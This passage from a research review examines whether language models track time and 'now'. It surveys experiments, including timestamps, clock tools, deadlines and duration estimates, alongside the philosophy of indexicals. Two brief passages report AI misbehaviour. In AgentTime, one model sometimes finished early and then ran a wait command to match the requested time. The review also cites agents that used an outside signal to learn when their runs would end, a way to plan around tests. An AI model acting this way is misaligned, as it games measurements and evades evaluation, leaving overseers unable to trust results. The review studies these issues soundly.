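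| Model | No cues | Token counts | Accurate times | Misleading times | Misleading times and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 99.9 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9 | 100 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
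| QwQ-32B | 91.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

Only the last two models, which reason at length before they answer, consistently relied on the log when it conflicted with the length of the replies. Given both token counts and misleading times, Qwen2.5-7B chose the longer reply in 87% of cases, although the log showed that reply had taken less time.

Wang and colleagues' experiment supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that models can perceive the passage of time. In the versions without a log, they told the models in the prompt that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed, so the models only had to judge which text was longer. A person could do the same with two printed pages without knowing how long either took to write. The models also never had to give a duration in seconds, which would have required knowing the speed.

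### Does a hurried answer show a sense of time?

The second experiment used 2,017 questions on everyday science, mathematics and graduate-level science. The researchers asked each question twice, once normally and once with an added sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." On average, the urgent version shortened answers by 10.6% for everyday science, 8.4% for mathematics and 5.5% for graduate-level science, the hardest set. Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets and rose by up to about four percentage points on the hardest.

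This could mean that the models had learned that shorter answers take less time. But Wang and colleagues point out a simpler possibility: words like "quick" and "brief" often appear in similar contexts, so asking for a quick answer may produce a brief one. Researchers could test between these explanations by keeping the urgent sentence the same and changing how fast they tell the model it writes. If the model shortens its answers to save time, it should shorten them less when told it writes 200 tokens a second than when told it writes 50.

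The third experiment was a game called BombRush, in which a model moves around an eight-by-eight grid to find a hidden bomb within 300 seconds. Every token it writes while reasoning uses up time, and before each move the game shows how many seconds remain. For comparison, the models also searched for treasure with no time limit. The table gives the average number of tokens per move, and how often the written reasoning in BombRush mentioned the time pressure or that writing less would save time.

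| Model | Tokens per move, no limit | Tokens per move, BombRush | Mentions time pressure | Mentions that writing less saves time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 238 | 287 | 64% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60 | 64 | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 580 | 673 | 88% | 28% |
| QwQ-32B | 2,472 | 2,624 | 45% | 7% |

All four models wrote more per move with a time limit than without one. But within a game, Llama and QwQ wrote less as time ran out, while their output in the treasure hunt stayed steady. These two models seem to have responded to the countdown, which is better evidence than the answers to hurried users. However, the game gave the models the time, so BombRush tested whether they could use that information, not whether they could keep track of time themselves.

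*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) compares timed negotiations with and without a countdown. Two copies of GPT-5.1, in the version ChatGPT used at the time, had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job offer. In one condition, they were told only the total time, at the start. In the other, each message also included the number of seconds left.

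| What the negotiators knew | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| Total time only | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Total time and seconds left at each turn | 97 of 300 (32%) |
| A limit of 5 to 9 turns instead of a time limit | 98–100% |

The results with a turn limit show that the models could negotiate and work towards a deadline they could count. They also had some information about speed, because the rules timed each message at 150 words a minute. At that rate, a message of 93 words, the average without updates, took about 37 seconds. The models could have used this to keep a rough running total of the time, but the low rate of deals suggests that they didn't, so knowing the speed is necessary but not sufficient for turning words into seconds.

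In further tests, Sehgal and colleagues found that a phrase conveying urgency sometimes worked better than the exact number of seconds left. A model calculating the remaining time should have gained more from the number, so part of the improvement probably came from the urgent wording. Telling the models to estimate, before each turn, how much time was left helped some and made others worse.

### When is earlier information too old?

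An assistant that looked something up earlier in a conversation has to decide whether to rely on that result or look again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this decision with TicToc, a collection of conversations. It covers 76 scenarios, from lists of United Nations members, which seldom change, to stock prices, which change every second.

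The researchers made three versions of each of 1,864 conversations, differing only in the time before the user's last question. The gaps were around three minutes, three days and three months for slowly changing information, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for the fastest-changing information. At least five people judged whether the assistant should answer directly or call the tool again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges had a clear preference.

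In one scenario, a tool reports the waiting time for a table at a restaurant. Suppose the tool returns 45 minutes, and the user later asks again how long the wait is. The assistant should repeat the answer if three seconds have passed, and check again if three hours have passed. People may disagree about what it should do after three minutes, and if they did, the researchers would have left that version out.

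The score gives equal weight to the two kinds of case:

score = ½ × (share of cases needing the tool in which the model called it + share of the other cases in which it answered directly)

In the restaurant example, a model that always calls the tool is right after three hours but wrong after three seconds, so it scores 50%. A model that never calls it also scores 50%.

Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just over 55%. A low score was expected, because the three versions of a conversation are identical without them. More importantly, no model scored above 65% even when every message had a timestamp.

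Several findings help to explain why the timestamps did so little:

- They made most models call tools more often in both kinds of case, including those where the earlier result was still good.
- Models called tools more in longer conversations, even when the researchers compared conversations with similar gaps. They seem to have treated the number of turns as a measure of age, much as the Token-Time Hypothesis suggests, although ten quick messages may take less time than two slow ones.
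- When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, they mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.
- Adding the elapsed time itself, such as "2 minutes passed", made no difference for most models and helped a few by only one to four percentage points.

The last result is the most informative because it shows that calculating the elapsed time was not the main difficulty. Even with the correct figure, say two minutes, a model still has to estimate whether a waiting time or a membership list is likely to have changed. Zhang and Choi address the same problem in their work on how long facts last.

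A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer instruction included examples, such as measuring a plant's soil again after four days but not after five minutes. This instruction substantially improved the performance of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but made little difference for most of the other models.

Cheng and colleagues also trained five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They used direct preference optimisation, which compares two responses and adjusts the weights to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the responses were a tool call and a direct answer, and the training pushed their likelihoods further apart when the annotators agreed more strongly. All five models improved greatly on 26 scenarios held out of training. This suggests that they learned something general about when information becomes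 too old, but nobody has shown that the same training would help larger models as much.

### Coming back a month later

TicToc tests whether a model decides to check again. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models also change their advice once they know the time. In one example, a user talks on 1 March 2026 about a medical check-up scheduled for 6 May. The notes include how to prepare for it and a plan to rest "tonight" and continue "tomorrow". The user returns to the same conversation on 5 June and asks how to spend the evening.

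By then the appointment has passed, but nothing in the conversation shows whether the user went. A good answer might suggest a quiet evening or ask what the user has coming up, but it would not tell the user to prepare for the appointment.

The researchers used similar conversations, all in Chinese, about events such as visa interviews and thesis defences. They kept each conversation the same and changed only the date on a simulated clock that the models could consult. They tested five models through commercial services.

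All five models first took a separate test of calendar arithmetic. Three got all 70 questions right and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 69. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, got 57, mostly because it failed to recognise past dates.

The four stronger models also tended to call the clock only when they needed the date, doing so in 157 of 168 conversations (93.5%) where the user's message didn't include it and in 30 of 168 where it did. But after the event had passed, 42 of 92 answers still treated it as upcoming, even though the model had just called the clock.

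The researchers examined 346 answers in which the date was available and the model's reasoning was visible. In 342 of them, the reasoning stated that the event's date had passed, but 116 of those still advised the user to prepare for it. On 5 June, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning noted that the check-up had been a month earlier, but its answer told the user to write down the details of the 6 May appointment, go to bed early and try again tomorrow. Unlike Perry's professor, who got up when he realised that his meeting was starting, the model didn't change its advice when its reasoning reached the equivalent conclusion.

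Su and colleagues then made the date harder to overlook by putting it in the user's message, placing a clock result in the context before the model began, or adding a note stating both dates and whether the event had passed. The table shows how many answers still treated a past event as upcoming. The totals vary because some conditions covered more kinds of event and some answers were unclear.

| Model | Clock available | Date in the message | Clock result supplied | Note that the event has passed |
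|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |

Supplying the time helped qwen3-vl-plus most, which never called the clock after an event had passed. Two other models usually called it but still gave bad advice, so supplying a clock result helped them much less. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made no such mistakes in any condition, although its predecessor made many, so not all current models have this problem.

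A longer absence didn't help either. When given the clock result, the models treated the event as upcoming in 18 of 93 answers after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. One possible explanation, the researchers suggest, is that the models read "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as if the user had just written them. Frege's example of "today" and "yesterday" shows why this is a mistake.

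The note fixed one error but may have encouraged another, which is assuming that the user had completed the event. Of the 189 answers given with the note, 102 contained words suggesting this. The count includes some cautious phrases, so not all of these answers were mistakes. A date in the past doesn't show that the user kept the appointment, and an assistant that assumes they did may never suggest booking another.

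### How the two findings fit together

Both studies found that models can fail to use the time even when they have access to it, but they fail at different points. In TicToc, the Qwen3 models seldom mentioned the timestamps, whereas in the later study the models correctly stated in nearly all their visible reasoning that the date had passed. Asking about "tonight" may have made the date seem more relevant than a timestamp at the start of a message does. The later study also used newer models, which may explain some of the difference.

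The studies also seem to disagree about whether it helps to do the calculation for the model. Adding "2 minutes passed" hardly improved the TicToc scores, while a note that an event had passed removed the error completely. A model that is told the elapsed time must still judge how quickly the information changes, but a note that the event has passed settles the question that the advice depends on. Software can easily add such a note for an appointment with a known date, but a timestamp alone isn't enough to calculate whether a restaurant's waiting time is still right.

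### How long will this take?

Models are also poor at estimating how long their own work will take. Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how many seconds they would take on each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The median estimates of two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were closer, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, but their estimates had no significant relation to how long each task took. Someone who guessed 20 seconds for every task could also be right on average without knowing anything about the tasks.

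Garikaparthi suggests that the larger models draw on what their training text says about how long tasks take people. A person might need several minutes to write a short program that a model writes in a few seconds.

The models could usually tell which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer. On 26 pairs chosen to defeat simple rules of thumb, they did no better overall than guessing. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of 11 pairs in which the task that sounded harder was quicker. This is weak evidence of a consistent bias, because there were so few pairs and the two tasks' durations often differed by less than a second, but it fits the idea that the model judges duration by how hard a task sounds.

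The models' estimates were not much better after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds. For longer jobs in which it used tools, it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. The first estimate is far too long and the second far too short, so multiplying every estimate by the same factor would not correct both.

Newer models do much better when they can consult a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three of them 222 tasks and told them how long to work on each, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each model ran in its developer's software for carrying out tasks (Claude Code for Anthropic's model and Codex for OpenAI's). The table shows how closely they kept to the time, and how much longer they worked when asked to spend 16 times as long on the same task.

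| Model | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Typical error factor | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

These figures reflect more than a model's knowledge of the time. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, so it may have known how much time was left and stopped because it considered the job finished. On open-ended tasks, where there is always more to improve, its working time followed the time requested much more closely. Astra sometimes kept to the requested time without working throughout. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to wait.

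Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the models, after a run, to estimate how long it had taken. When the researchers removed the times from the record of the run, the typical error grew by a factor of 5 for Sol, 2.5 for Astra and 1.9 for Fable. The models' better estimates therefore came largely from reading times in the context, not from an internal sense of duration.

### What each remedy fixes

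No single remedy covers every step from getting the time to acting on it.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp on each message | Shows the gaps between messages and what "tomorrow" meant in each one | The model may ignore the timestamps, and they don't show time passing during an answer |
| Clock tool | Gives the current time, including in the middle of a long task | The model has to call it, and needs an earlier time to compare |
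| Elapsed time or date comparison calculated by software | Removes the arithmetic | The software has to know which dates matter |
| Training | Teaches the model when elapsed time should change what it does | The model still needs the time from somewhere |

Timestamps add little overhead and should be the default for any conversation that a user can resume. They are also the only option in the table that records when earlier messages arrived. A clock tool can't recover this later, because it gives only the present time. The clock is more useful for long tasks, where the model may work for hours before the next message and the timestamp on the user's request is soon out of date. A clock reading also becomes slightly out of date while the model writes, but this matters only for very fast tasks.

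*ChronoState* (2026) proposes giving a model the elapsed time through a hidden number instead of visible text, without changing the model's weights. The model would not need to detect a timestamp, but other software would still have to measure the time correctly.

Giving models better control of time also carries a risk, because information that helps an agent meet a deadline could help it plan around the end of a test. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

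In the painkiller example, suppose the user's first message arrived at 09:00, the second at 11:00, and the packet says to wait four hours between doses. Timestamps let the model calculate that two hours have passed, and a model that uses them properly will tell the user to wait until 13:00. If the user had first written "I took a painkiller earlier" instead of "I've just taken a painkiller", neither the timestamps nor a clock would show when they took it, and the model would have to ask.

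## What would a model need in order to represent "now"?

A model would need a record of the present that changes as time passes, and its words, plans and actions would all have to depend on that record. A date line gives a model the right date at one moment but doesn't update afterward. Since about 1990, researchers have designed records that do update, though for reasoning programs very different from language models.

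### Which time does a model's "now" pick out?

Suppose a user asks at 17:55 whether a certain pharmacy is open. The model searches for a few minutes and writes "It's open now" at 17:59. The pharmacy closes at 18:00, and the user reads the reply at 18:10. The word "now" could pick out any of four times:

- when people wrote the model's training text, a year or more earlier
- when the user sent the prompt (17:55)
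- when the model produced the word (17:59)
- when the user read the reply (18:10)

Philosophers have discussed the same problem with recorded messages. On Kaplan's theory, "here" and "now" refer to the place and time of speaking, so "I am not here now" should be false whenever anyone says it. But the sentence is usually true when an answering machine plays it. *The Answering Machine Paradox* (Sidelle, 1991) gave the puzzle its name.

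One answer is to keep Kaplan's rule, under which "now" refers to the time of recording. The message is then false, and callers work out what its owner meant to tell them. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen argues that "now" refers to the time when the machine plays the message. Michaelson objects in *Shifty Characters* that this works for answering machines but not for postcards. If a friend writes "It is beautiful here now" on a card, he means the day he wrote it, not the day it arrives. Cohen suggests that the postmark may supply the date. But the friend might post the card weeks later, after the weather has turned bad, and what he wrote would still be true.

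A third answer, from the philosopher Stefano Predelli, is that "now" refers to the time the speaker intended. Suppose someone leaves a note saying "I am not here now", expecting their partner to read it at six o'clock, but the partner comes home at ten. Predelli takes "now" to mean six o'clock, while others think it means ten.

Michaelson proposes that each medium has its own convention, so "now" means the time of playback on an answering machine and the time of writing on a postcard. The table applies all four answers to the pharmacy reply.

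| Answer to the puzzle | Time that "now" picks out | Is "It's open now" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of recording | 17:59 | Yes |
| Time of hearing | 18:10 | No |
| Intended time | Just before 18:00, if the user's expectation of a quick reply counts | Yes |
| Convention of the medium | Unclear, because chatbots are new | Unclear |

The intended time is hard to determine because it isn't obvious whose intention counts. If a model has no intentions, the intended time must be the user's or the developer's.

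Conventions can also take time to develop. Michaelson's example is video wills, in which "today" can mean either the day of the recording or the day the family watches it. Chatbot replies may similarly lack a settled convention. People usually read them within seconds, so it rarely matters whether "today" means the day of writing or the day of reading, but it does matter for a report that a model writes overnight for someone to read in the morning.

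Software may also save a reply and send it to several users. *Indexicals and utterance production* (2010), by Dylan Dodd and Paula Sweeney, distinguishes the speaker, the production of a sentence and the means of delivering it. A saved reply is produced once but delivered many times, so "the flight is now boarding" could be true when one user reads it and false when another does. A model can avoid this problem by stating the time, as in "The pharmacy closes at 18:00."

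None of the four answers makes "now" refer to the time of the training text. If a model's reply in 2026 gives the president of 2024 as the one in office "now", the reply is false, not a true statement about 2024. The training text determines which period the model's information comes from, but not what "now" refers to in its reply.

### Reading someone else's "tomorrow"

Models also have to interpret such words in text that other people wrote. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, tested this with the English Indexical Dataset, which has 400 multiple-choice questions for each of the words "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". The questions about "tomorrow" used pairs of sentences like these:

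- Last summer, John said that Chris was going to Greece tomorrow.
- Last summer, John said, "Chris is going to Greece tomorrow."

Without quotation marks, "tomorrow" means the day after the writer's today, so the trip is still to come. Inside quotation marks, it means the day after John spoke, so the trip was last summer. The models had to say whether Chris had gone or had yet to go. Each sentence came with a short background story that made one reading more natural, such as one in which Chris plans everything far ahead, but the correct answer depended only on the quotation marks.

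Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the writer's own tomorrow every time, GPT-4o did so 94% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 83%, so they were mostly right without quotation marks and mostly wrong with them. They did much better with "I", averaging 99% accuracy without quotation marks, although DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17% on quoted sentences with a misleading story. The models' answers for "here" followed the story almost completely in sentences without quotation marks.

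The models may have answered the "tomorrow" questions by matching the word to the answer, without working out whose tomorrow it was. They had to choose between the past and the future, and "tomorrow" nearly always goes with the future. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, and Oğuz and colleagues checked a quarter of them. In their published examples for "you", the labels for the two answers appear to be swapped, so the scores for that word need particular caution. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

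Even a perfect score would not show that a model knows what day it is. Suppose an email dated 3 March says "the engineer is coming tomorrow". A model that knows the rule for "tomorrow" can work out that the visit is on 4 March, but it can't tell whether the engineer has already come unless it knows today's date. Lingens, the amnesiac lost in the library, could work out what every "here" in the books around him refers to and still not know where he was. Conversely, a dog that runs to the door when the bell rings responds to the present without interpreting any word for it.

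### A robot with a moving "now"

*Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time* (Ismail and Shapiro, 2000) describes how to build a "now" into a program that acts. Their program, Cassie, had controlled a wheeled robot that found and followed people in a room, and a simulated robot that cleared unexploded bombs. Cassie accepted commands in simple English and reported what it was doing.

Cassie stores each changing fact with a label for a time, such as "the alarm is sounding at t3". These labels are not clock readings. Outside this store of facts, the program keeps a variable called NOW, which holds the current time's label. Whenever Cassie acts, the program gives NOW a new label, so Cassie does not have to infer the change. Old facts remain correct because each keeps its own label.

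This arrangement solves a problem with rules. Suppose an operator wants Cassie to leave the building when the fire alarm sounds. If the rule covers any time at which the alarm sounds, Cassie will leave on learning that it sounded yesterday. Putting the current time into the rule doesn't work either, because that would be the time when the operator gave the rule. Ismail and Shapiro call this the problem of the "unmentionable now". They leave the time out of the rule and have the program supply it when it applies the rule:

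1. At t1, the operator gives the rule: when the alarm sounds, leave the building.
2. At t2, the operator tells Cassie that the alarm sounded at t0. The program compares t0 with NOW, which is t2. They differ, so Cassie stores the fact and stays.
3. At t3, the alarm goes off. NOW is also t3, so the program applies the rule and Cassie leaves.

Cassie doesn't need a separate belief that t3 is now, because the program makes the comparison whenever it receives a new fact.

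The "fleeting now" is a different problem, which arises because finding something out takes time. Suppose the operator tells Cassie to cross the street if the walk light is on:

1. At t1, the program asks whether the light is on at t1.
2. Cassie turns its camera to look. Because this is an action, NOW changes to t2.
3. The camera shows that the light is on at t2.
4. The program still has no answer for t1, so Cassie stays on the kerb even though the light is on.

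The proposed remedy is to keep several NOWs of different lengths. In everyday speech, "now" may cover an hour in "I am now sitting in my office" and several years in "I am now working on my PhD". At the crossing, t1 becomes a longer NOW that covers the whole task. While Cassie looks, the program places a shorter NOW on top of t1 and updates only the shorter one. Once Cassie has seen the light, the program removes the shorter NOW and returns to t1. It assumes that the light was on throughout t1, and Cassie crosses.

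Ismail and Shapiro present this only as a sketch. They acknowledge that the assumption about the light needs justifying, and it could be dangerous if the light had just changed. They also leave open exactly when the program should switch between NOWs. But the example shows that the task determines how precise a "now" must be.

### What a date line lacks

A date line in a prompt works much like an earlier proposal by the computer scientists Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque. Their program would store facts under fixed time labels and keep one sentence identifying which label is "now". Only that sentence would need updating as time passed, just as an app can update a date line without changing the rest of the context.

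Ismail objects in *Now* (2012) that the program would then have to avoid storing any conclusion containing "now", since it would soon become false. A chatbot has the same problem when its app refreshes the date line, because every "tomorrow" it wrote earlier then points to the wrong day. The program would also lose its old beliefs about the present each time the sentence changed, which is an odd way for memory to work.

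Ismail instead proposes keeping NOW outside the store of facts, in a lower layer of the program that also handles perception and movement. He argues that people feel time passing and do not normally have to work it out. The table compares this kind of variable with a date line.

| | Date line | NOW variable |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Software may write it only once per conversation | The program changes it at every action |
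| Place | In the context, among other text | In the part of the program that applies rules |
| Effect on a rule | The model has to connect the date with the rule | The program compares the times automatically |
| Length of the present | Usually a day | Can vary with the task |

Another approach is step logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis introduced in *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (1990). It builds the passing of time into reasoning by representing the current time as a whole number that goes up by one with every reasoning step. Ismail points out that this leaves no way to record an event that happened between two steps if the program learns of it later. A language model that counted its own tokens would have a similar clock, but it would stop whenever the model was not writing.

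### Four conditions for a working "now"

These designs, together with the philosophy of *de nunc* belief, suggest four conditions that researchers could test.

A representation of "now" has to update on its own as time passes. Ismail requires this of any adequate account because thinking and acting both take time. Researchers could test this by leaving a system alone for an hour or a week, then repeating a question whose answer depends on the time, without mentioning the delay. The system could use a clock, but it would fail if it needed a user to type in the new date.

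A model must also use the same "now" for verb tense, plans and judgements about which facts still hold. Cassie's NOW determines the tense of its reports and which rules it follows. The planner in *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then* compares the time elapsed with the deadline while making its plan. *Time-situated Agency* adds that a system reasoning in time may no longer hold a belief it once held. One could test a model by moving the date forward a year and checking whether its tenses, plans and judgements change together. In van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments, models often changed the year they named but not their tenses.

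Third, a "now" has to prompt action without the time first having to be identified. Perry's professor could have learned many descriptions of noon without getting up. In *Now-thoughts*, Romdenh-Romluc (2022) argues that many thoughts about the present don't pick out a time, but only register that something is happening. Someone who runs a hand over a tray of apples and says "Urgh, slimy!" doesn't have to be thinking of any particular apple, and someone who feels warmth and thinks "now the sun is shining" doesn't have to be thinking of a particular time. They could be wrong about the sun, but not because they mistook some other time for now.

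Researchers could test this by telling an agent to stop work when an alarm sounds, then sounding the alarm during a task. The agent should stop without being told that the time of the alarm is the present time. In Ismail's design, clock time matters only when a rule refers to it. A shopper who finds that he is spilling sugar fixes the bag at once. He would need the clock only if he had decided to fix it at 12:05.

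Finally, a clock must be able to correct the model's "now". If Cassie's NOW moves only when Cassie acts, it stays still through an idle afternoon. Ismail mentions an internal "pacemaker" as another way to move NOW. He also lets the robot store clock readings as ordinary facts, such as "the clock shows 12:02 at t3". The robot can't be wrong that t3 is now, but it can be wrong about the clock time at t3, and a better clock can correct that error. A test would start a system with the wrong date, let it read a reliable clock and check whether its later answers and actions change. Gemini 3 failed this kind of test when it took the correct date as further evidence of a simulation.

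| System | Changes by itself | Governs tense, plans and facts together | Prompts action directly | A clock can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no date | No | No | No | No, because it has no clock |
| Model with a date line | Only if software refreshes the line | Partly, depending on the model | No | Usually the date, less often the tenses |
| Agent with a clock | Only when it gets a new reading | Partly, depending on the model | Only if other software alerts it | Usually the date, less often its advice |

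A model on its own can't act when noon arrives. A timer can start it then, but good timing would be evidence only about the timer. An agent can read the clock correctly and still give advice for the wrong time, as several models did in Su and colleagues' tests.

### Is a date in the context enough?

Suppose a woman has lost her sense of the date after a long illness, and each morning she reads the date from a wall calendar that a nurse keeps up to date. Her case helps to test three views about what a model needs to represent "now".

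The simplest view is that a date in the context is enough. People get the time from watches and phones, and we still say they know it. Lespérance and Levesque's proposal of a single updated sentence is close to this view, although they made it for a different kind of program. The woman's example seems to support the view, since after reading the calendar she knows the date and can keep her appointments.

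A person who checks a calendar because she has forgotten the date already has a present to attach it to. She can see that she is looking at the calendar now, and she notices when it gets dark and when she is hungry. A model receives "today is 7 October 2026" in the same form as "today is 4 June 2019" in an old article, and has to have learned which of them describes its own situation. A date line also doesn't update as time passes.

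On a stricter view, a model needs a continuously updated link to a clock. Work on step logic and its successors comes closest to this view. *Stop the World! I Want to Think!* contrasts reasoning about time from a "timeless" present with reasoning that itself takes place in time, and argues that AI needs much more of the second kind. The best argument for the stricter view is that any stored statement of the time may become false while the agent is still thinking.

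The strict version requires too much. The woman checks the date once a day and manages well, and Cassie's original design needed no clock at all. Both have something that changes between readings, often enough for what they need to do. A date that changes every morning is enough for remembering birthdays, but crossing a street requires updates every second or so. A language model therefore needs a link that updates as often as its task requires.

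The most sceptical view is that a model only produces the "now" of a speaker it portrays. A model can write "now" as a soldier in 1916, a blogger in 2010 or an assistant in 2026, and on this view the assistant is just another character. OLMo 2 fits this view, since it gave a consistent current year only after training on examples of an assistant's answers.

An argument in Plumer's *A Here-Now Theory of Indexicality* (1993) would support this view, though he wasn't writing about language models. He holds that using a word requires thinking it, and that producing it without thinking it is "mere parroting". Playing a recording does not count as using its words again, though listeners may treat it as if it did. If models don't think, their "now" would be like a "now" on a recording. Some philosophers similarly explain answering machine messages as make-believe, in which the caller pretends that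 the owner is speaking at that moment, and a chatbot's user might be doing the same.

The woman also copies the date from a page, but she means it as the date of her own day and acts on it. So copying the date from the context doesn't by itself show that a model is only playing a part. Anyone who thinks it is only playing a part has to argue that the model has no present of its own for the date to describe.

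That is harder to argue about agents, because they act at real times whatever character they play. Suppose the woman recovers and acts in a play set in 1916. On stage she says it is now 1916, but she leaves when the theatre's fire alarm sounds. Researchers could give an agent a similar part, a clock and a real task due at noon. If it met the deadline while staying in character, something other than the character's "now" would be guiding its actions. If it treated the deadline as a century away, the sceptical view would gain support. Neither result would settle whether the agent thinks about the present in Plumer's sense.
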